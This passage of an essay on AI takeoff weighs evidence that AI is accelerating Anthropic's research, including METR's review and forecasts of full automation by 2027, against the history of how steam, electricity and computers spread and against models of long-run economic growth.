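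Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, makes the same calculation in reverse. For overall progress to double, software has to advance perhaps 2.5 to 3 times as fast. After allowing for uncertainty in METR's figures, she estimates that this requires researchers to get four to nine times as much done. She then raises her estimate to about ten times, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. She pictures this as everyone at Anthropic getting ten working days for each day that passes outside, which would achieve much more than hiring ten times as many people.

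Anthropic's staff informally put their own speed-up at about twelve, which agrees with Cotra's figure, but both numbers are rough and may agree by luck. Cotra calls hers very uncertain. When METR (2026) reviewed a survey of staff in an earlier Anthropic risk report, it found that the survey gave little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the questions were coarse, and METR's previous research had shown that people judge such things badly.

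Her calculation assumes an elasticity of 1 between labour and compute. At 0.8, with equal weights, tripling the pace of software research takes about 14 times the labour instead of nine. At 0.5, no amount of labour is enough to triple it. If AI labour has made software research more than twice as fast, the most pessimistic views about how much compute limits research are wrong, at least for the compute Anthropic has now.

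### One faster pace, or faster and faster

A company's research speed can double once and then stay constant, or it can keep rising because each improvement brings the next one sooner. Suppose software efficiency used to double once a year, and the first doubling after AI began to help took six months. The table shows how many doublings follow in three cases.

| Months since the speed-up | Each doubling takes 25% longer than the last | Each takes six months | Each takes 25% less time than the last |
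|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| 12 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.4 |
| 18 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.8 |
| 21 | 2.8 | 3.5 | 7.2 |

After 21 months, software is about 11 times as efficient in the middle case and about 150 times as efficient in the last. The last case would reach its asymptote at 24 months if nothing stopped it. But after 12 months, the three cases are still hard to tell apart. At the old pace, efficiency would have doubled once by then, so average progress over the year is 1.8, 2.0 or 2.4 times as fast as before, all within METR's interval of 1.5 to 2.8. If the change began in October 2025, another six months of data could help distinguish the cases much more than the first twelve.

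So far, the evidence shows one step up to a faster pace. On the public scores, as nostalgebraist describes them, Anthropic's progress is roughly a straight line before late 2025 and a steeper straight line afterwards. The feedback may still be present. If ideas are getting harder to find, keeping the pace doubled takes more and more research labour, and Anthropic's human staff is growing at about its old rate. Cotra concludes that AI's help must have kept growing to maintain the faster pace.

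Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, takes the loop apart to see which links the new evidence supports:

- Better models supply more research labour. He now thinks this link is much stronger than he used to, because Anthropic got so much extra labour out of two years' worth of ordinary progress.
- More labour produces more research, even without more compute. He has raised his estimate only slightly. The report counts against the view that extra labour barely helps, but not against the view that compute will stop the speed-up at several times today's pace.
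- More research produces better models. This looks a bit stronger too, since some of the speed-up seems to have come from progress being easier than expected.

If AI has helped little, as those who doubt the first link think, something else must explain the faster progress. If hiring and experiment compute didn't speed up, each unit of research probably now achieves more, which strengthens the third link. Davidson sees definite evidence that progress is accelerating but says it "could still go either way". METR saw no sign of serious bottlenecks over the next twelve months, but it isn't confident about that, and Anthropic redacted its analysis of several possible bottlenecks.

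### Anthropic's threshold

Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for "dramatically accelerated progress due to AI". According to Cotra's summary, the company meets it if progress is, *or is expected to be*, twice as fast as the best sustained rate from before AI contributed much, and if AI's research is a plausible cause.

In August 2026, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), the private version of its risk report was less definite. The central estimate there was just below 2. Anthropic thought this more likely to be too high than too low, though it also considered a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in the private report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the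 catastrophic risk from Anthropic's mid-July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold.

In the first week of November, Anthropic told prospective shareholders that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 10 November, it said in an amended securities filing that it had met it. It based this claim on "what we expect from future models" and its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed from current models. The announcement therefore adds a forecast by people with excellent information, but no new measurement. Cotra thinks METR's findings already satisfy the definition. Anthropic could reasonably answer that AI accounts for only 80 per cent of a 1.9-fold speed-up, so AI's own contribution is about 1.7-fold, slightly below the threshold.

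### The sceptics

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, Naam (2026) calculates that AI's self-improvement loop would have to be five to ten times stronger just to sustain itself. He expects AI to progress incredibly fast compared with almost any other technology, but not to accelerate out of control. In his view, keeping up the present pace already takes exponentially more money, chips and people, and better AI may be needed just to keep progress from slowing down. He also thinks impressive-sounding gains in AI's usefulness lead to much smaller gains in research.

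Naam puts the strength of the feedback loop between AI and AI research at 0.1 to 0.2, on a scale where 1 is just self-sustaining. This is far below most estimates of r. Part of the gap may arise because estimates of r describe a laboratory that AI runs entirely, whereas today the tasks that people still do limit how much AI's labour speeds up research.

In September 2026, six weeks before METR's report, Naam also argued that there was no sign of acceleration. He would now have to explain the report's figures. His point about resources still holds, since Anthropic's compute and staff kept growing throughout the year METR measured. No company has yet shown what its AI would achieve with a fixed supply of chips.

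Salvaggio (2026), in *Confronting the Limits of Recursive Self-Improvement*, doubts that the benchmarks measure the right thing. Developers now train models on problems whose answers a computer can check, such as mathematics and code, and reinforce whatever habits produce correct answers, so the models do well on tests made of such problems. Their ability to choose what to investigate, or to recognise that an idea has failed, may not improve at the same rate.

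His best evidence is an experiment in which AI agents received research questions from papers that people had submitted to a leading AI conference but not yet published. The agents had to design a study, carry it out and draw conclusions, and the human researchers graded the results. The agents managed the engineering but failed at almost everything else. They used feedback poorly and kept pursuing approaches that plainly weren't working.

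This is strong evidence against full automation today, which METR doesn't claim either. It is weaker evidence about next year, or about the speed-up so far. People at Anthropic can choose the questions and leave the engineering to agents, and the work can go much faster even if the agents couldn't do the research alone. The evidence does suggest that human judgement could become the bottleneck. That may not last, since Chan and colleagues cite work in which AI was better than experts, in some situations, at predicting which research ideas would succeed. They also note that AI research produces many results a computer can measure, which makes Salvaggio's complaint weaker there than in, say, biology.

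### Forecasts of full automation in 2027

Chan and colleagues include scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic as well as the AI pioneers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. They argue that governments should prepare now for an intelligence explosion, though they don't predict one. They think AI could automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They cite a figure from Anthropic, where the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level supervision rose from 1 per cent in March 2026 to 26 per cent in August. They judge that AI doesn't yet contribute enough for progress to accelerate by itself, though the newest systems are probably getting close.

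The AI Futures Project's *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) goes much further and takes METR's figures to mean that AI alone has made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, the chance of this happening by November was below 4 per cent in even the most aggressive version of their model. Lifland and colleagues now expect a "superhuman AI researcher" in 2027 if nobody deliberately slows down. By this they mean AI so good that a company would rather lose all its human researchers than lose the AI, even if the company could replace those researchers with the best in the world. They put the chance of AI that can automate all white-collar work before 2028 at 35 to 65 per cent.

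They reach their date for the superhuman researcher in several ways.

| Method | Result |
|---|---|
| Extend the recent growth in AI's research taste | July or September 2027 |
| Extend how much faster Anthropic's staff say they work | Mid-2028 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's work at each level of automation | Late 2027 |
| Extend the growing benefit from each extra point on the benchmark index | July or December 2027 |
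| Keep only the runs of their full model that match a speed-up of 1.7 | February 2027 |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because most of these methods use data from one company over roughly one year. If METR has overestimated AI's share of the speed-up, several of the dates move later. The earliest date, in February, also moves later when Lifland and colleagues require their model to match an additional, smaller speed-up of 1.2 in May 2026. The model then implies that AI's contribution has been growing more slowly than in most of the runs that produced the February date.

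Most of the methods also extend a trend without counting further acceleration from automation, so the true dates could be earlier. Cotra finds that a naive extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year if the speed-up keeps compounding. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman researcher in 2027 not far below 50 per cent.

The project's own record is a reason not to conclude too much from a single report. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) found in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measured progress was running at about 65 per cent of the pace in *AI 2027*, their 2025 scenario in which AI automates coding and then reaches superintelligence within a year. By July, they had raised this to about 75 per cent. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their forecasts had hardly changed. In November, they calculated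 that AI's speedup of research was five months ahead of the scenario. These figures compare different things, so they can all be right, but the forecast now depends heavily on the November figure, which Anthropic's redactions make the hardest to check.

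## How long past technologies took to spread

Even if AI replaced every researcher at Anthropic in 2027, the rest of the world would notice little until people put the results to use. Most important inventions have taken decades to come into wide use. Gradualists treat this record as some of their best evidence, but whether it applies to AI depends on what caused the delays.

### The S-shaped curve

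A new technology usually spreads slowly, then quickly, then slowly again, so a graph of its users over time looks like a stretched letter S. The simplest equation for such a curve is the logistic:

dP/dt = bP(1 − P/K)

P is the share of people who have adopted the technology, K is the ceiling that this share approaches, and b sets the speed. At first there are few users for others to learn from, so P grows slowly. It grows fastest at half of K, then slows because fewer people are left to adopt the technology. If K is 100 per cent, b is 0.5 a year and 1 per cent of people have adopted, the share rises by only 0.6 percentage points in the first year. The share takes almost five years to reach 10 per cent and nearly nine more to reach 90 per cent. The early part of the curve is close to exponential growth from a low base.

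The classic study is Griliches (1957), *Hybrid Corn*. Hybrid corn, which breeders produce by crossing inbred lines, yields more than ordinary corn, but American farmers adopted it at very different times and speeds. Griliches fitted logistic curves to the records of states and smaller farming districts, and described each area by the date adoption began, the slope of the curve and its ceiling. He attributed the late starts mainly to seed producers, who had to develop suitable hybrids for each area and went first to the areas where they expected to earn the most. The slopes and ceilings depended partly on how much farmers gained by switching. Griliches (1960) found the same S-shape in farmers' purchases of combines, corn pickers and balers.

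Hybrid corn was in effect a method for producing inventions that somebody had to apply separately in each place. Language models are similar, since a general model often needs a lot of work before it is useful to a hospital or a law firm. But the study doesn't suggest that adoption has a fixed speed. If the speed depends on profit, a technology much more profitable than hybrid corn should spread faster.

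Counting adopters also leaves out how much they use the technology. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito find in *Five Facts You Need to Know About Technology Diffusion* that technologies no longer follow a logistic curve once the measure includes intensity of use. A company that already uses AI can later use a thousand times as much, whereas a farmer who adopts hybrid corn can plant only as much as his land allows.

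The speed of takeoff depends heavily on how quickly a technology spreads. Suppose a technology would double world output once everyone used it, and output rises linearly with adoption. If adoption goes from 10 to 90 per cent in four years, output grows by about 15 per cent a year over that time. If it takes forty years, output grows by about 1.4 per cent a year.

### Steam

James Watt patented his improved steam engine in 1769, but steam did not supply as much power in Britain as water did until 1830. Crafts (2003), in *Steam as a General Purpose Technology*, estimated how much steam added to the growth of output per worker. For engines in mines and factories, he multiplied the growth in horsepower per worker by the engines' share of national income, then added the savings from cheaper steam power. He made a similar calculation for railways.

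| Period | Yearly growth in steam horsepower per worker | Stationary engines' share of national income | Yearly contribution of engines and railways to productivity growth (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1760–1800 | 4.3% | 0.1% | 0.01 |
| 1800–30 | 3.9% | 0.4% | 0.02 |
| 1830–50 | 4.2% | 0.5% | 0.20 |
| 1850–70 | 5.2% | 1.2% | 0.38 |
| 1870–1910 | 3.9% | 2.2% | 0.21 |

Horsepower per worker grew by roughly 4 or 5 per cent a year throughout. The contribution of the additional engines still rose more than twentyfold, from 0.004 percentage points a year to 0.09, because the same growth applied to a larger part of the economy. Railways supplied most of the increase after 1830. Steam's total contribution peaked about 80 years after Watt's patent, at less than 0.4 percentage points a year. Crafts left out indirect benefits, such as those from factories clustering in cities, and thinks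 that including them would strengthen the case for a late peak.

For much of the 80 years that gradualists can cite, steam engines were not yet good enough to be worth buying. Watt's engine burned 12.5 pounds of coal to do work that needed 5 pounds by the middle of the nineteenth century and 2 by the early twentieth. Steam power cost a Lancashire mill about £20 per horsepower per year in both 1800 and 1830, then fell to £8 by 1870. Engineers in Cornwall, where coal was expensive, pioneered high-pressure engines early in the century, but these were not economical in textile mills until a better boiler appeared in the 1840s. If AI speeds up its own improvement, the wait for a product worth buying could shrink even if customers remain just as cautious.

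### Electricity and the redesigned factory

Electricity is a better example of slow adoption, because engineers understood its potential long before most factories benefited. The first central power stations opened in 1881. In 1899, electric motors still provided less than 5 per cent of the mechanical power in American factories (David 1990, *The Dynamo & the Computer*).

In a steam-powered factory, one large engine turned long overhead shafts, and belts carried the motion down to the machines. Many owners first used electricity in "group drive", in which a motor turned a shorter shaft for a group of machines. They often added motors to the old equipment and left the rest of the factory as it was. The larger gains came from "unit drive", which gave every machine its own motor. Buildings no longer had to support heavy shafts, so owners could build lighter, single-storey factories. Managers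 could arrange machines in the order of the work and repair one section without stopping the others. Devine (1983), in *From Shafts to Wires*, concludes that the extra output from the same labour and equipment mattered more than the energy saved.

Owners had little reason to knock down a serviceable steam-powered mill, so the new design spread only as firms put up new buildings. Architects and engineers also had to learn how to design such factories, one site at a time. *General Purpose Technologies and Surges in Productivity* (David and Wright, 1999) reports that electricity's share of factory power rose from just over 50 per cent in 1919 to nearly 80 per cent in 1929. Together with the figure for 1899, these shares fit a logistic curve with a growth rate b of about 0.14 a year, which takes roughly 31 years to go from 10 to 90 per cent.

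American manufacturing productivity (output relative to labour and capital combined) grew by less than 1 per cent a year for about three decades before 1919, then by more than 5 per cent a year from 1919 to 1929. Growth accelerated in 13 of the 14 main industry groups, which suggests a common cause.

Electricity was probably not the only cause of the acceleration. David could statistically link about half of it to the electric motors factories had installed. David and Wright point out that electricity had also become cheaper, Ford's assembly-line methods were spreading, and the end of mass immigration had helped push real hourly wages 50 to 70 per cent above their level a decade earlier. Expensive labour gave firms another reason to reorganise. The forty-year lag therefore reflects how long several changes took to coincide, and it might have been different in another country or decade.

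### Computers

In 1987 the economist Robert Solow wrote, "You can see the computer age everywhere but in the productivity statistics." Figures that Crafts compiled show a modest effect even then. Computers, software and telecommunications added 0.68 percentage points a year to the growth of American output per worker between 1974 and 1990, 0.87 points in 1991–95 and 1.79 points in 1996–2001. Steam never added as much as 0.68 points a year. Crafts had already argued in *The Solow Productivity Paradox in Historical Perspective* (2001) that the contribution of computing was relatively large before 1995, and he suspects that the real puzzle is why people expected so much.

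The apparent trend across the three cases, from 80 years for steam to 40 for electricity and about 25 for computers, depends partly on the starting date chosen for computers. The 25 years are counted from the first microprocessors, around 1970. Businesses had been buying electronic computers since the early 1950s, and counting from then gives about 45 years, slightly longer than for electricity. AI also has more than one possible starting date. In 2026, language models that can hold a conversation have been a mass product for about four years, while the field of AI is about seventy years old.

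David (2000), in *Understanding Digital Technology's Evolution and the Path of Measured Productivity Growth*, argues that such transitions take decades because a technology needs new equipment, skills, organisations and laws to go with it. His 1990 paper also identified a difference between computers and electric motors that is a reason to doubt AI will bring quick results. An old factory eventually wears out and its owner has to rebuild, but a company's records and procedures don't wear out, so it can keep working around them indefinitely.

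### Adoption lags across countries

Comin and Hobijn (2010), in *An Exploration of Technology Diffusion*, measured adoption delays for 15 technologies in 166 countries over two centuries. They found that countries adopted a technology an average of 45 years after its invention, and that the delay was shorter for newer technologies.

A follow-up study, *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022), explains how to infer these lags without a record of when a technology arrived. The curves of a technology's use over time have much the same shape in different countries, but some are later or lower than others. If one country's curve runs 30 years behind another's, its adoption lag is 30 years longer. If its curve is lower, the country uses the technology less intensively, perhaps because of barriers to adoption or because its economy allocates resources badly.

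The 45-year average includes many poor countries and measures how long a technology took to arrive, whereas a takeoff depends more on how quickly the leading economies come to use it heavily. Comin, Hobijn and Rovito find that countries caught up with one another three times as fast in technologies developed since 1925 as in older ones. A chatbot can become available in most countries on the day of its release, so by this measure AI's adoption lag in many places is close to zero. Countries will then differ mostly in how much people use AI, which is hard to infer from a short lag.

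### Investment that the statistics miss

Productivity can also look worse than it is while firms prepare to use a new technology. Suppose a firm has 100 employees who each produce one unit a year, and ten of them spend a year reorganising the business around AI. Output falls to 90 units, so measured productivity falls by 10 per cent. The ten employees have created a better way of working, but the statistics don't count it as output. If the ten then return to production and the firm makes 120 units a year, measured productivity rises by 33 per cent, although it is only 20 per cent higher than before the reorganisation.

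Brynjolfsson, Rock and Syverson (2018), in *The Productivity J-Curve*, call this pattern a J-curve because measured productivity dips before it rises. After including uncounted investment connected with research, software and computer hardware, they estimate that American productivity was 11.3 per cent above the official level at the end of 2004 and 15.9 per cent above at the end of 2017. The effect for AI was still small but growing.

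Their numbers imply that official statistics missed about 0.3 percentage points of growth a year between those dates. That is a lot when growth is 1 or 2 per cent, but it is too little to hide the 19 per cent a year that Christiano's slow takeoff requires. Preparation for AI might hide more growth, since AI could affect more kinds of work. Weak productivity figures in the next few years would therefore be poor evidence that AI is useless, though they would show that a large economic transformation had not yet happened.

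### "AI as Normal Technology"

The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor apply this history to AI in their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*. They distinguish between inventing a capability, applying it in products, and the adoption of those products. In an example from Jotwell, an online journal of legal scholarship, training a better language model is invention, building a legal research tool on it is application, and persuading law firms to use the tool is adoption. According to Jotwell, Narayanan and Kapoor think most advances in generative AI so far are inventions, with few applications and little adoption.

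Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor divide adoption into two parts. People first have to learn to use a product, which tends to happen slowly but predictably. Organisations and laws may then have to change, which is much less predictable because many parties have to agree. In *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, they give the example of air traffic control, which still relies on mid-twentieth-century technology although everyone can see its drawbacks. A better language model would not by itself get that technology replaced.

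Their prediction of slow effects doesn't depend on AI progress stalling. They say that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how sympathetic anyone is to their view. This is consistent, but it means that only evidence about use can test the theory. They cite one such piece of evidence from an opponent. Kokotajlo's 2021 forecast of AI up to 2026 proved very accurate about the technology, but he has conceded that most of his predictions about its social effects were not even in the right direction.

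Narayanan and Kapoor also make a stronger claim, that recursive self-improvement won't lead to superintelligence. They argue that the limits on building and deploying powerful AI lie outside the system, so an AI can't remove them by improving its own design. The history of steam, electricity and computers provides little evidence for this claim. It shows that a powerful technology can take decades to change an economy, but not that its makers need the rest of the economy to adapt in order to keep improving it.

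### How AI differs from a factory motor

An electric factory needed power stations, cables, motors and often a new building. Somebody who wants to try AI needs only a phone or computer, which they probably already own. In Griliches's terms, this brings forward the start of the curve but doesn't guarantee a steep slope. Narayanan and Kapoor note that hardly anyone used OpenAI's reasoning models in the year after they appeared, even though ChatGPT's users could select them from a menu. GPT-5 then began choosing the model automatically, and use rose sharply. The example supports the case for slow adoption because people ignored a valuable capability that was easy to reach. It also supports the case for fast adoption because one software update removed the obstacle for all of them, which no maker of electric motors could have done.

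AI can also do some of the work needed to adopt it. A coding agent can write the software that connects it to a company's records, whereas an electric motor couldn't help redesign a factory. The architects who learned to design electric factories had to train successors, but every copy of an AI can start with the same knowledge. AI could therefore reduce the kind of delay that scarce expertise caused in electrification. It would do less about the delay caused by old mills that still worked, because a firm may still prefer a working system to a better one that would disrupt its business for a year. AI also can't grant itself the licence that some work, such as practising medicine, legally requires.

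The most serious objection is that AI could accelerate inside laboratories before most firms have adopted it. Scott Alexander, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, treats recursive self-improvement as central to his disagreement with Narayanan and Kapoor. They reply in their guide that it isn't central for them, because they expect the limits outside the system to hold whether or not it happens. But an AI company can use a new model in its own research before anybody outside has seen it. In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought AI developers were nowhere close to recursive self-improvement, and this claim has held up worse than their others. METR found that Anthropic now improves its models about twice as fast as before, mostly because of AI, which is hard to reconcile with the claim unless "recursive self-improvement" means full automation.

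### Software as a test

Generative AI is furthest advanced in programming, which therefore offers early evidence of how quickly adoption turns into output. A 2026 survey found that more than 70 per cent of software developers used AI every day. In *Who is using AI to code?*, Daniotti, Wachs and colleagues trained a program to recognise AI-written code in more than 30 million changes by 160,097 developers. They estimated that AI wrote 29 per cent of Python functions (small units of code) in the United States, and that the American lead over other countries was shrinking.

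AI adoption has gone far enough to make its effects harder to measure. A 2025 trial found that AI made experienced programmers 19 per cent slower. When METR (2026) ran a new experiment, many more developers declined to take part because they did not want to do any of their work without AI. Those who would benefit most from AI were probably the most likely to refuse, so METR considers its new estimate of AI's benefit unreliable and probably too low. METR thinks AI helped developers more in early 2026 than it had a year earlier.

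*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief announced in June 2025 that AI should double their output within a year. The chief measured output by pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues review before accepting them. The announcement alone had little effect. Developers' output rose by about 12 per cent when they started using AI and kept rising with practice, and the company reached its target in the tenth month. Over that period, AI's share of the company's pull requests rose from very low to about 90 per cent.

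Ten months is very short compared with the time electrification took. But conditions at the company were unusually favourable, since it paid for unlimited use of AI tools and encouraged experiments. He and colleagues therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound for the industry. When they control more strictly for other changes during the same months, the gain falls from 100 per cent to about 50 per cent. Extra working days explain at most a fifth of the increase, however, and the additional pull requests were larger, so developers did not reach the target by splitting the same work into smaller pieces.

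Two details bear on whether AI can carry out its own adoption. The gain was larger in code projects the company had started since 2022 and barely present in its old ones, some dating back to 2012. AI evidently had more trouble with old code, the software equivalent of the old mill. But the company adapted quickly when human reviewers couldn't keep up. Each reviewer's load doubled, and within months automated review covered more changes than human review did. People increasingly approved changes without comment. The share of changes the company later had to reverse stayed flat, though that doesn't rule out problems that take longer to appear.

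Developers can submit twice as many pull requests without customers receiving twice as much software. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) traced AI's effects through the whole process of producing software, using data on more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. The study matched each developer who adopted AI tools with a similarly active one from a year earlier. The tools ranged from autocomplete, which suggests the next lines of code, to agents that work alone.

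| What developers produced | Output after adopting all the AI tools, as a multiple of output before |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Saved sets of changes ("commits") | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Released versions of software | 1.3 |

Most of the gain disappears before the software reaches users. Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the people who still review code and manage releases. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25 between AI's output at one stage and human effort at the next. Under the formula used earlier for labour and compute, with equal weights, unlimited AI output would then raise the result of a single stage by at most 26 per cent. This limit would rise as AI took over the later stages too.

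The study found even less effect on users. From mid-2025, more new apps appeared in most of the four large marketplaces it covered, but total use of apps in their first three months, judged by ratings or downloads, had not increased in any of the four. Perhaps the additional apps were poor, or people need longer to find good ones. The data are consistent with either explanation.

These results fit Narayanan and Kapoor's separation of stages better than they fit the idea that AI removes the delays. But they also suggest that parts of the process are moving much faster than they did with electricity, at least in software. Autocomplete alone raised releases by about 10 per cent, and adding the newer agents took the gain to 30 per cent, all within four years of the first widely used coding assistant. Four years after the first central power stations, electricity had done almost nothing for factories.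 A forecaster who applies the forty-year lag to AI is ignoring this difference.

### Which takeoff this history can slow

The record of past technologies is good evidence about impact takeoff, which depends on millions of organisations changing how they work. It is weak evidence about capabilities takeoff, because AI companies have recent code, expert users and no outside customer to persuade, and adoption has been quickest under those conditions. Demirer and colleagues also had no data on software that companies write for internal use, so their figures don't cover the code AI companies use for their research.

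Slow adoption can make a takeoff fast by Christiano's economic test. Suppose 1 per cent of firms use a valuable but limited AI today, and superintelligence arrives in five years. If adoption follows the curve of factory electrification, only 2 per cent of firms will use the limited AI by then, and the economy will look much as it does now. If adoption instead takes four years to go from 10 to 90 per cent, about 71 per cent will use it. A gradualist who relies on long adoption delays to keep growth moderate must therefore also show that laboratories won't make rapid progress in the meantime.

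Slow adoption can indirectly slow AI laboratories, which need money from customers or investors to buy chips. If businesses stopped finding new uses for AI, the laboratories would struggle to pay for larger training runs, and progress would depend more on better software. Weak sales had not limited them in this way by August 2026, when the combined revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic was three and a half times its January level.

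## Past accelerations and jumps as precedents

Steam, electricity and computers raised productivity growth by a few percentage points a year at most. A takeoff would be a far larger change. The spread of farming, which began about 10,000 years ago, and the Industrial Revolution may be the only past changes of comparable size. After each, world output grew many times faster than before. Both sides of the takeoff debate use these accelerations as precedents and also look for precedents in the records of single technologies.

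### Three modes of growth

Hanson divides economic history into growth modes, long periods in which world output grows at a roughly constant rate. He describes three of them in *Economics Of The Singularity*, a 2008 article for the magazine IEEE Spectrum.

| Mode | Time to double | Speed-up over the previous mode |
|---|---|---|
| Foraging | about 250,000 years | – |
| Farming | about 900 years | about 250 times |
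| Industry | about 15 years | about 60 times |

The figure for foraging is an estimate of population, which rose from about 10,000 to about 4 million over two million years. Hanson suggests that if a fourth mode brings a similar speed-up, the world economy will double every week to every month. Dividing the 15-year doubling time by his factors of 250 and 60 gives a slightly slower range, from about three weeks to three months.

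The forecast depends heavily on how one fits the curve. Hanson (1998) tried two models in *Long-Term Growth As A Sequence of Exponential Modes*. One adds up four exponentials, much as the simple model of AI output added AI to everyone else. The other combines three modes in a formula that lets the old and new economies help or replace each other. The two fit the past almost equally well, with average errors of 1.8 and 1.7 per cent. But the second, which Hanson prefers, gives a next doubling time of 1.3 to 2.3 weeks, while the first gives anything from under three weeks to four years, depending on which past speed-up repeats. An economy that doubled every 1.3 weeks would grow about a trillionfold in a year, while a four-year doubling is the pace in Christiano's test for a slow takeoff.

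Hanson also fitted both models to the data up to 1900 and used them to forecast growth in the twentieth century. World output grew 37-fold in that century. The sum of exponentials predicted 35-fold growth, and his preferred model predicted 22-fold.

Gradualists can find support in Hanson's explanation of growth within a mode. As in his argument about Engelbart, he attributes most of it to many small improvements, and he expects the world economy to improve more smoothly than any of its parts because it has so many of them. A new mode also starts small inside the old one. The number of scientific journals has doubled about every 15 years since 1750, when world output still took about a century to double, so someone counting journals could have seen the pace that the whole economy would later reach. But Hanson notes that fast-growing parts of the economy almost always slow down as they run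 into the limits of the rest, and nobody in 1750 could have known that science would be an exception.

Critics can point out that each switch was quick compared with the growth before it. The Industrial Revolution took a few centuries, but output had been doubling only every 900 years. If it took 250 years, that was a little over a quarter of the old doubling time, and the same fraction of today's 15-year doubling time is about four years. Hanson's estimate is similar. If the next transition is as gradual as the Industrial Revolution, he expects output to be doubling annually within three years of the first unusual growth, and perhaps to grow a millionfold in the two years after that.

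Such a transition would fall close to the line between slow and fast takeoff on Christiano's test. If output grows by 5, 10, 25 and 50 per cent in four successive years, it slightly more than doubles, so a one-year doubling after that would make the takeoff slow. If it grows by 5, 5, 15 and 50 per cent, it rises by only 90 per cent, and a one-year doubling after that would make the takeoff fast.

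Hanson has also argued against expecting any one invention to cause a transition. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, also from 1998, he calculates that a technology could bring explosive growth only if it greatly raised the return on the worst investment anyone still makes, which means improving almost every kind of capital at once. He thought all new technologies together might do this in about 150 years. By 2008 he thought a machine that could replace human labour might do it sooner, because wages make up about two-thirds of income in rich countries and such a machine would affect nearly everything.

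### Christiano's test on ancient output

AI Impacts checked whether world output had ever doubled in some number of years without first having doubled in four times as many. It found two apparent exceptions:

- Between 4000 and 3000 BC, output doubled in 1,000 years, though it had never before doubled in as few as 4,000.
- Between 10,000 and 4000 BC, it doubled in 6,000 years, and there is no record of an earlier doubling within 24,000. At the last recorded pace before that period, a doubling would have taken about 45,000 years.

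There was nearly a third case. Output doubled in the 300 years after 1300, and it had not doubled in the 1,200 years before 1300. But it had doubled in the 1,200 years ending in 1200. Output fell between 1100 and 1300, so part of the growth after 1300 was probably recovery.

The Industrial Revolution was therefore slow by this test, but the switch to farming apparently was not. In Hanson's preferred model, the switch to farming was sharp because farming competed with foraging for land and labour and mostly replaced it. The change to industry was gradual because industry and farming helped each other. Christiano expects the same kind of complementarity to slow an AI takeoff. On this reading, AI would resemble early industry if it made workers more productive and early farming if it replaced them.

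The evidence for the two exceptions is very weak. AI Impacts took most of its figures from a series by the economist J. Bradford DeLong. He calculated ancient output from population estimates, assuming that income and population growth had the same relationship in prehistory as they had between the early nineteenth century and the Second World War. The population estimates are no more reliable. Garfinkel (2020), in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?*, traced the standard ones for 10,000 to 400 BC, a period that includes both exceptions, to a single speculative paragraph in an old book. AI Impacts' result therefore shows only that a fast takeoff by Christiano's test may have happened before.

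### One accelerating trend or a few jumps

Hanson's modes are not the only way to describe the same history. In 1993 the economist Michael Kremer proposed that growth had been accelerating all along. More people have more ideas, better ideas produce more food, and more food supports more people. As long as most people live near subsistence, the gains turn into extra population, so a larger population also grows faster. In symbols,

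dY/dt = sY^(1+B),

where Y is population or output, s sets the pace, and B measures how strongly growth depends on size. The growth exponent p is 1 + B, so any positive B leads to a singularity. Kremer's estimates of B were a little above 1, which means that the growth rate roughly doubled each time the population did.

Roodman (2020), in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate*, fitted a similar equation to world output since 10,000 BC and added random shocks to represent events such as plagues and lucky inventions. He estimates B at 0.55, which makes each doubling take about 32 per cent less time than the one before. Output doubled between 2000 and 2019. If the next doubling took 13 years, the one after that 9, and so on, infinitely many doublings would be complete by about 2060. His full model gives a median date of 2047.

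Roodman's date is earlier because the world has recently grown more slowly than his equation implies. Without the random shocks, a singularity in 2047 would require growth of about 6.5 per cent a year in 2019 and nearly 9 per cent in 2026, while the IMF forecasts 3.1 per cent for 2026. Roodman takes the result as a sign that the world economy is less stable than two centuries of fairly steady growth suggest. He doesn't expect infinite output, but he thinks the economy could grow enormously, most plausibly because of AI, or collapse, for example by exhausting natural resources.

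The equation also fits the Industrial Revolution badly. In a less technical essay, Roodman describes fitting his model only to data up to 1700 and simulating the next 120 years many times. Actual output in 1820 was higher than in about 95 per cent of the simulations. When he repeated the exercise for later dates, actual output was above the 90th percentile in 1870 and 1913, but at a low percentile for every date since 1990. When he fitted the model to income per person instead of total output, income reached infinity by 6600 BC in the typical simulation.

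Garfinkel argues that a single change around the Industrial Revolution explains the record at least as well as a long acceleration does. He stresses how little anyone knows about growth before then. Two other analyses point the same way:

- Yakovenko, in *The Math of Human Population Growth and CO2 Emissions*, finds that population at first grew exponentially after 10,000 BC and began to follow a curve like Kremer's only around 1700.
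- Philippon (2023), in *Additive Growth*, finds that productivity rises by roughly equal *amounts* each year, which is slower than exponential growth, and that these amounts stepped up around 1650, 1830 and 1930.

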